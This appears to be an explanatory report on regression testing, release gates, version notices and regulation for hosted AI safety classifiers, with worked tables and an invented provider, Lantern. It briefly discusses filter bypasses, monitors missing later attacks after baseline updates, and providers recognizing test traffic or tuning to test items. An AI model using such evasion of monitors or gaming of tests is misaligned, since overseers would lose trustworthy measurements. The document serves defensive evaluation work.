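A release gate is a set of conditions that a new version must meet before it can replace the old one. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes the gate in SIFT, a system from the software company FlowX.AI that sorts documents and retrains itself on its own traffic. SIFT's owner marks some labels as critical, such as non-disclosure agreements. SIFT rejects a new classifier if its F1 score on any critical label is lower than the current classifier's. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, with recall, the share of relevant items that the classifier finds.) SIFT also rejects a new classifier that does worse than the current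 one on a fixed set of examples that is kept out of the training data.

Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version on news articles, with "business" as the critical label:

| New classifier | F1 on business articles | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Current version, for comparison | 0.609 | |
| Retrained with labels from Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.694 | Accepted |
| Retrained with labels from GPT-5.4-mini | 0.693 | Accepted |
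| Retrained after a deliberate corruption of 60% of the business labels | 0.345 | Rejected |

The gate made the right decision on all three candidates, but these were easy cases. They don't show how it would handle a loss of two points, and Răduță and colleagues didn't test it on documents that change over time.

A safeguard provider would also have to change two of the rules. One is that no critical label may get worse. Even if a new version is exactly as good as the old one, its measured F1 on any given label will be lower about half the time. With five critical labels and independent results, it would pass all five checks only about once in 32 attempts. The gate should therefore allow small drops. Since these can add up over successive versions, it should also compare each new version with a fixed early one.

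An F1 score can hide a loss of detection. A filter with 80% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 0.80. So does one with 96% precision and 69% recall, though it misses 31% of harmful messages instead of 20%. Setting separate limits on misses and false alarms avoids this. In Sandoval and Topcu's experiments, a retrained safety classifier caught about six points more harmful content on average, but in four of five attempts it blocked more harmless content than their limit allowed. A gate based only on detection would have accepted the extra blocking.

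Sample size also limited how reliable their gate was. They allowed detection to fall by up to five points, but tested each candidate on 300 labelled items, which left a standard error of three to seven points, so chance could easily decide a borderline case.

A change to a safeguard often looks good on the examples that inspired it, so Uber tests changes on separate examples. Its safeguard compares each message with a written list of what the agent may do, and an update edits that list. Before anyone proposes an edit, Pal and colleagues divide the examples into a discovery pool and held-out pools, keeping near-duplicates and variants of one attack on the same side of this split. Ideas for edits come from the discovery pool, but an edit must meet fixed limits on three kinds of held-out examples: clear-cut cases, attacks and live traffic. Someone who didn't make the edit must then approve it.

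To test the method, they split a benchmark into thirds and scored each version of the list on a third that hadn't influenced it:

| Version of the list | Accuracy | Unwanted messages approved | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.9% | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| After one revision | 96.1% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| After two revisions | 96.7% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

The improvement after the first revision is convincing. The second revision seems to have blocked more legitimate messages, but the increase is from about nine to thirteen, out of roughly 335 in each third. Each version also received different messages, so the comparison isn't paired and can't be used to count negative flips.

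Pal and colleagues report that, in live use, the safeguard wrongly blocks under 1% of messages and wrongly allows under 2%. They don't say how many messages they checked or how many proposed edits the gate has rejected. These studies show that gates can work, but not how often one has stopped a harmful update in a real product.

A deployer can build its own gate from the same ideas. The limits below are only examples:

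| Check | Limit | If the new version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious harms | No new misses, unless a person has reviewed and accepted them | Reject |
| Other harms | Detection at most 2 points lower | Reject |
| Random harmless traffic | False-positive rate at most 1.5 times the old one | Reject |
| Known past failures | None returns | Reject |
| Boundary messages | No fixed limit | Staff read the changes |
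| Items without a verdict | None | Run them again; never count them as passes |

### Log-only running, staged release and rollback

A test suite contains only what its authors thought of, so a version that passes the gate should next run on live traffic in log-only mode beside the old one. To compare the two error rates, staff only have to read the messages on which the versions disagree, because the rest affect both versions equally. Here is an invented result from 50,000 messages:

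| | Messages | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new version flags | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Only the old version flags | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Staff read 400 messages and found that the new version catches 40 more harmful messages and blocks 160 more harmless ones. They still don't know how many harmful messages both versions miss. To estimate that, they would need to read a sample of the messages that both let through.

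If staff can't read all the disagreements, they need to prioritize them. *RiskBlend* (2026) ranks test items partly by how far the score moved between versions and how close it is to the threshold. Staff can use such a ranking to decide what to read first, but they shouldn't use it to decide which items to run, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found no warning sign that works across all updates.

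Running a safeguard in log-only mode can't show how people react to being blocked. A customer may reword a question or give up, and an attacker may try again until something works. Uber therefore lets a new list block a limited share of traffic before it takes over completely. On a site with 2,000 messages a day, a 10% stage would take nearly twelve days to collect the 2,300 messages in the earlier calculation. False alarms will probably show up first, because customers complain about them. Staff should keep reading a sample of passed messages during this stage, since nobody complains about a harmful message that got through.

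Rollback means returning to the previous version when something goes wrong. Uber's safeguard keeps each list as a separate, unchanging copy and distributes it as a settings file, so staff can restore the old list without reinstalling software. But a rollback also brings back the old version's mistakes. If the update blocked a jailbreak that attackers are using, the deployer may do better to keep the new version for that category and restore the old one for the others, if the safeguard allows it.

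### A control set for services without versions

Customers of many hosted safeguards can't run the old version, but they can save its answers. Pozzobon and colleagues, who found that Perspective's scores had changed, recommend that people who keep adding new language models to a benchmark rescore a control set of texts with each addition. If the scores have changed, they should rescore all the earlier models too. A deployer can also rescore a control set on a schedule, for example every night.

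Testing a safeguard on fixed texts isolates changes in the service better than watching live traffic does, because the texts never change. If a pharmacy's filter suddenly flags twice as many customers, the cause may be the filter or a flu epidemic. But if the scores of fixed texts move by more than they normally vary between runs, the service has changed.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents a public system that regularly sends text from Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues to OpenAI's moderation endpoint and several language models. In August 2025 it recorded a substantial rise in GPT-4.1's refusals to repeat text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. The records show when the behaviour changed but not why, and both changes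 were in the language models, not the moderation endpoint.

The control set can detect much smaller changes if the safeguard returns scores instead of only a yes or no. If an update changes the verdict on 1% of texts like those in the set, 300 texts have a 95% chance of including at least one that flips. At 0.1%, the chance is only 26%. Scores reveal smaller changes because retraining usually moves nearly all of them slightly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used the probabilities that some language models return with their answers, and detected changes as small as a single step of further training. A few dozen texts may therefore be enough for a safeguard that returns precise scores, but one that returns only yes or no needs more, preferably near its decision boundary.

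A nightly run will usually reveal such a change within a day, and a weekly run within seven. Either way, the deployer finds out after customers do. Still, the runs leave a record of when the change happened. Donoher's team asked Microsoft when its filter had changed and couldn't find out, but with regular runs it could have found the date in its own records.

*MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendations, records the time, model name, average and median scores, and share of items that set off an alert in each run. It then compares the results with baselines from two periods. A deployer could record the same data for a safeguard, using the past month as a baseline to spot a sudden jump and the first month to spot a gradual decline.

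Cost is rarely an obstacle with so few texts. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) notes that OpenAI's endpoint is free and most others charge by the amount of text. For larger sets, *Did the Model Change?* (2021) offers a method that chooses the most informative items as it goes and needs up to 90% fewer requests than random sampling. The paper also found that 12 of the 36 combinations of commercial service and dataset it examined shifted significantly between 2020 and 2021.

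A control set misses a change that affects only topics it doesn't cover, or one the provider reverses before the next run. It may also miss a change that reaches only some regions or customers. A change in scores doesn't show whether the service got better or worse unless the texts have labels. If the false-positive rate has drifted, the deployer can adjust its threshold as it would for a probe.

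### Stale suites and providers who tune to them

Old test items can show whether a safeguard has kept its earlier abilities, which is the main purpose of a regression test. But a fixed suite goes stale. Răduță and colleagues concede that a frozen set can't block a regression on a kind of document that it doesn't contain. Similarly, a suite from 2024 wouldn't test for a jailbreak from 2026. Newer items are needed to test whether the safeguard copes with current traffic, and the deployer should report the results on old and new items separately.

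Renewing a baseline can also cause a monitor to miss later attacks. In simulations, Sandoval and Topcu repaired the system after each attack, added that attack to their monitoring software's baseline of normal traffic, and then began another. In two of the five series they ran, a later attack raised no alarm. A deployer that keeps updating its baseline should therefore keep the original one as well.

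A provider may learn the test items and tune its safeguard to improve only on those. It might also recognize test traffic and treat it differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of hosted language models that avoids recognizable patterns for this reason. A deployer can similarly mix control texts into its ordinary traffic at varying times.

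Deliberate cheating is probably much rarer than an ordinary bug fix that is too narrow. Suppose a customer reports 50 missed messages, holds back 50 similar ones, and the provider adds the reported messages to its training data. If the next version catches 45 of the reported messages but only 6 of the held-out ones, the classifier has mostly learned those particular messages. If it catches 40 of the held-out ones, the fix also works on similar messages, and it matters little that the provider had seen part of the test. This check is more important when many customers share one public test suite, because every provider can then train on it.

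## How regression tests and change notices could be standardized

A provider that wants to tell its customers what an update broke has to design both the test and the notice itself, because the best-known AI standards contain neither. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, tell organizations to test and monitor their systems but leave the choice of test to them. (Both bodies publish many narrower documents, and one of those may go further.)

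The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that, as of its October 2026 update, one standard, on how providers organize quality management, had appeared and the rest were still in development.

### Partial precedents

MLCommons, the industry body that took over Dynabench, comes closest to a standardized regression test with AILuminate, a benchmark that grades how complete AI systems respond to hazardous prompts. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes how a tester sends the system prompts and records the answers, and how specialized models decide which answers break the guidelines. Some prompts form a public practice test, and the rest a hidden official one.

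Because AILuminate tests the whole system, a large change in a safeguard can look small. Suppose a filter stops 80% of harmful prompts, and the language model behind it refuses 90% of the rest. Then 2% of harmful prompts get a harmful answer. If an update cuts the filter's detection rate to 60%, that share rises to 4%. The filter misses twice as many prompts, but the benchmark result changes by only two percentage points. Counting harmful answers also can't show that a filter has started to block harmless questions.

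MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a rule worth copying, which is that a change to any element that affects the end-to-end workflow creates a different system for the purposes of the benchmark. A company that replaces its filter therefore can't apply the old grade to the new product. MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark compares a system's results with and without attacks. A regression test would need the same kind of comparison between two versions of a safeguard.

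People who maintain evaluations already version their tests. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running language models through benchmark tasks. Under its *Task Configuration Reference*, contributors should raise a task's version number for any breaking change and document what changed. Readers then know not to compare a score of 71% on version 2 of a task directly with 68% on version 1.

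*Task Versioning*, from the British government-backed evaluation collection Inspect Evals, gives each task a version made up of a number and a letter. The number goes up when new results may no longer be comparable with old ones, and the letter changes when users have to run the task differently. A change from 1-C to 2-C, for example, would mean that results may not be comparable but the task is run the same way. A moderation service could add such a letter to its ordinary version number, so that developers could tell whether they had to rewrite code or only re-test.

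These projects version the test, but a deployer also needs a version for the safeguard. Release notes for safeguards are uneven. In April 2026 F5 (2026), a security company that sells guardrails, told customers that it had fixed a fault that made every prompt look blocked to some users. F5 explained that the prompt history showed that not every prompt had been blocked, so customers could tell that the filter's decisions had been unaffected. F5 also said it had removed some old guardrails after deprecating them for over a year, but that entry gives no figures on how verdicts will differ without them.

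### Ten requirements drawn from Perspective's failures

Hartmann and colleagues went through the ways in which Perspective had failed researchers and derived ten requirements for a successor:

| Group | Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Reproducibility | A pinned, citable version of the model, dataset and metric behind every result |
| Technical | Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where that stops applying |
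| Technical | Contextuality | Scores that take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Technical | Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Technical | Multilinguality | Separate results for every supported language |
| Governance | Independence | Open-source code, free of any vendor and of the systems it evaluates |
| Governance | Transparency | Weights, training data and labelling rules open to outside audit |
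| Governance | Legitimacy | A definition worked out with affected communities, with disagreements recorded |
| Governance | Accountability | Continuous audits, with the findings and the fixes published |
| Governance | Sustainability | Funding that doesn't end when one funder leaves |

Pinning a version lets people repeat a query years later and get the same measurement. To be accountable, maintainers would have to publish a changelog and also report what they changed in response to each problem that auditors independent of them found.

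Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, shows why audits need access to the training data as well as the scores. Early versions scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw published this failure and ran a public competition on it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare for a commercial provider. But when later studies found that Perspective flagged African-American English too often, outsiders couldn't trace the cause because Jigsaw hadn't documented who labelled the data or what text they saw.

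Funding is the least settled requirement. Perspective was free because one company paid for it. Hartmann and colleagues want several institutions to share the cost of a successor, so that maintenance would slow but not stop if one withdrew. They concede that no lasting way to fund this exists and that research grants run out long before a classifier stops needing updates. They don't estimate the cost. As a first step, they ask three scholarly associations, in computing, computational linguistics and communication, to set up a permanent working group with its own funding. The group could also take over tools that providers retire.

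Hartmann and colleagues argue that no available classifier is both reproducible and valid. Detoxify, the most used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages to Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's endpoint lists a dated snapshot as well as an alias whose underlying model may change, so their criticism that it offers only the alias is too harsh. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma let users supply their own definition as a written policy, but the paper finds that people version those policies no more carefully than providers versioned models.

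Hartmann and colleagues say that their list mainly reflects researchers' priorities and may leave out those of practitioners. The two groups differ most over updates. A researcher comparing online abuse in 2022 and 2026 needs a classifier that never changes, while a deployer needs one that is updated to catch new jailbreaks, with enough notice of each update to re-test it. Open weights help an auditor trace a bias, but they also let attackers test their methods in private. Scoring with context requires sending the provider more of the customers' personal data.

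### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers update AI devices without a new application for every change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the procedure. A manufacturer submits a plan for future changes along with its application to sell the device. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes.

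The plan has three parts. The first is a description of the changes. The second is a protocol for how the manufacturer will develop and test them, which the law firm Knobbe Martens notes includes acceptance criteria set in advance. The third is an impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays and plans to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. Its protocol might require the new version to find at least 92% of the fractures in a fixed test set, with at most 8% false alarms. Under the plan, the company can release a version that finds 93% with 7% false alarms, but not one that finds 91%. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that an update that fails the criteria needs a new submission.

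According to Ballard Spahr (2025), a plan can cover only changes within the device's intended use, and most changes to the plan itself need a new submission. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA recommends a "limited number" of specific modifications. The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers use the procedure. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorized plans under all three of its main routes for approving devices.

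The procedure applies to a safeguard only when the safeguard is part of a medical device, which excludes the filter on a shop's chatbot. If a company sought clearance for a chatbot that diagnoses skin conditions and has a filter to stop it recommending doses, the plan would probably have to cover updates to that filter. This would be difficult with a hosted filter that its provider retrains at will, because the company couldn't describe the changes in advance.

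### Substantial modification under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and some regulated products. Providers must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and repeat it after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system goes on the market that the first assessment didn't foresee or plan and that affects compliance. Changing the purpose the system was assessed for also counts.

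The European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment, but only for systems that "continue to learn" once in use. A filter that the provider retrains in the laboratory and then deploys as a replacement doesn't obviously fit that wording. The provider could still argue that the change isn't a substantial modification, because the definition excludes planned changes.

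*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Microsoft, lists reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails and changed safety thresholds among the changes that may alter a high-risk system's risks. Such a change is substantial only if it affects compliance and the provider hadn't planned it. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

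Europe and the United States differ most in who checks the plan. In the United States, the FDA reviews it. In the EU, providers assess most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, including those for hiring and education, without an outside body. CERRE notes that providers also choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider could therefore write and approve a plan that covers almost any retraining, although it would have to defend the plan if an authority investigated.

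An approved change to one AI system can also make another perform worse, even if nobody has changed the second system. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The risk score's maker recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate. But the alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was validated on and may perform worse. A probe on a chatbot can fail in the same way when the company updates the language model.

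The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The dates that matter for safeguards are now:

| Date | What starts to apply | Safeguards it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Filters on image, video and audio generators |
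| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education | Filters built into those systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Filters built into those products |

The ban has the most direct effect on safeguards. It covers a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The regulation lists prompt guardrails and content filters as possible safeguards, which count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk. A supplier's update that weakened the filter could therefore make a legal generator illegal without any change to the generator's own code. The regulation doesn't prescribe a regression test, but without one a provider would find it hard to show that its safeguards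 still meet this standard.

From December 2027, the maker of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers. The agreement has to specify the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply, and the amendment added fines for breaches. A company that sells hiring software could use this requirement to demand version identifiers and change notices from its filter's supplier, although the law doesn't mention either. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

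Most moderation filters will remain outside the high-risk rules, because an ordinary support chatbot isn't a high-risk system. The rules also don't cover high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless the maker significantly changes the design afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This exemption gives makers a reason to leave an old system unchanged, perhaps even when its filter needs replacing.

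### A draft test report and notice

A minimal standard for safeguards could borrow the FDA's idea of a plan for future changes. Once a year, each provider would publish what kinds of retraining it expects, how it will test each update, and how much worse any group of results may get. Updates within those limits would need only a short notice. For any other update, the provider would publish a full test report, give customers time to prepare, and keep the old version available for a while after the switch.

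Take an invented provider, Lantern, which moderates text in English and Spanish. Its plan says that an update may newly miss at most 3% of the harmful items in any group, and may raise the false-positive rate in either language by at most a quarter. In early 2027 Lantern retrains its classifier to catch coded references to self-harm. At the default threshold of 0.70, the test gives these results:

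| Test group | Items | Flagged before | Flagged after | Right before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, English | 600 | 85% | 88% | 1.5% |
| Self-harm, Spanish | 600 | 68% | 82% | 1.0% |
| Harassment, English | 600 | 80% | 81% | 3.0% |
| Harassment, Spanish | 600 | 75% | 71% | 7.0% |
| Harmless, English | 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless, Spanish | 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

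The last column is the negative flip rate within each group. Over all 2,400 harmful items, detection rises from 77% to 80.5%, and a provider that published only those two figures could call the update an improvement. But in Spanish, the new version misses 42 harassing messages that the old one caught and catches only 18 that the old one missed, which is very unlikely to be chance. It also flags 70% more harmless Spanish messages. Both results break the limits in the plan, so Lantern has to issue a full notice:

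| Field | Lantern's entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 5.0.0-B replaces 4.2.0-B |
| Parts changed | Classifier weights only |
| Effect on harmful text | Catches more self-harm in both languages; catches less harassment in Spanish |
| Effect on harmless text | Flags more in Spanish; almost unchanged in English |
| Operating point | In Spanish, a threshold of 0.76 restores the 1.0% false-positive rate but lowers harassment detection to 66% |
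| Notice period | 2 March to 1 June 2027, with both versions available |
| Rollback window | Until 30 August 2027, by requesting 4.2.0-B |
| Emergency route | Not used |

The letter B hasn't changed, so developers know that their code will still work. Deployers can use the list of changed parts to see which tests they can skip. Under EU guidance on product rules, manufacturers similarly don't have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect.

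One Lantern customer, a bereavement forum, would probably switch to the new version on the first day because it cares most about self-harm. Another, a Spanish gaming site, could stay on the old version until the end of August while it presses Lantern for a fix or looks for a second harassment filter.

Every reply from the service would also include the version identifier. If a user complained about a message the filter blocked on 3 June, the deployer could look up which version blocked it. If Azure's replies had included this field, Donoher could have compared the version from July with the one from a few weeks later.

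In an emergency, the provider would move customers to the new version first and explain the change in full later. Suppose that in October Lantern learns of a working bypass of its weapons filter. It moves every customer to version 6.0.0-B that afternoon and publishes a one-line notice that the weapons filter is now stricter and likely to raise more false alarms on chemistry questions. It then has 14 days to publish the test figures and 90 days to describe the bypass, or longer if the bypass still works on other companies' products. A provider in a hurry might call every update an emergency, so the standard should require it to publish a yearly count of emergency updates and let an outside auditor examine each one.

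The exact periods and limits are debatable. Three months gives a deployer time to run both versions side by side and choose new thresholds, but a provider that retrains every month would have several old versions running at once. The provider could avoid most of this overlap by keeping updates within its plan, since those need only the short notice.

### Objections to the draft

Lantern's labels may be wrong for many of its customers. A crime-fiction site wants threats between characters to pass, but a school may not. Providers also don't share a list of categories. AILuminate includes defamation among its twelve hazards, while Microsoft's four harm categories don't include it. Each deployer therefore needs a private test suite with its own labels, and the standard should make that suite cheap to run by requiring free test requests during the notice period. Lantern could also publish both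 versions' verdicts on its practice items, so that the crime-fiction site could relabel the items and calculate its own flip rates. A deployer with nobody to do the labelling will still have to accept the provider's idea of harm.

Public test suites don't stay useful for long. MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) cites an assessment that gave 26 AI benchmarks a median score of 5 out of 100 for longevity, because systems memorize them, developers tune to them, or every system ends up with a similar score. A standard for safeguards could copy AILuminate's hidden test by having an outside body keep a test set secret, run the old and new versions of a safeguard on it, and publish only the rates.

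Testing a hosted safeguard reveals each sealed item to the provider the first time it is used. The tester would have to retire used items and pay for new ones, or run the classifier on its own computers if the provider agreed to hand over the weights. Sealing the items also makes labeling mistakes harder to catch, since outsiders can't dispute a label they can't see. Publishing the retired items would let people check the labels afterwards, but by then the provider may have released or withdrawn an update based on those labels.

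The draft notice may also help attackers more than the coarse notices that Anthropic and AWS publish. Anyone who wants to harass Spanish speakers can learn from it that the filter has got weaker. Restricting the figures to customers wouldn't keep them secret for long, because an abuser can open an account. For the most serious categories, such as weapons, the provider could give the figures to an auditor and publish only the category, the direction of the change and whether the update stayed within its plan. The case for publishing the figures is stronger for harassment, because abusers will find the gap by trying, and forum moderators need to know about it before then. Without data on how attackers use such notices, deciding which categories need restricted figures is partly guesswork.

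Small providers would find all this expensive. They would need thousands of labelled items, and a rollback window means paying to run two models for months. The duties could therefore come in tiers:

| Duty | Who would have it |
|---|---|
| Version identifier in every reply, dated notice, list of changed parts | Every provider |
| Flip rates on a shared test set, notice period, rollback window | Providers with many customers, or whose safeguards cover serious harms |
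| Sealed test and outside audit | Providers whose safeguards cover the gravest harms |

The duties in the first row take very little work, and they would be enough to end silent updates. The European Union's amended AI Act offers a precedent for lighter paperwork, since it lets smaller companies submit simplified technical documentation without lowering the level of protection their systems must provide. Company size alone would be a poor way to assign the tiers, because a company with three employees might make the self-harm filter for an app that thousands of teenagers use.

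A shared test set would spare such a company most of the labelling, but someone has to pay to maintain it. Testers paid by the providers would depend on the companies they grade, while deployers asked to fund the work would each have a reason to wait for the others to pay. MLCommons could perhaps run it, since it already maintains a hidden test and has members from industry, universities and civil society. It would need money every year for new test items in every language the safeguards cover.
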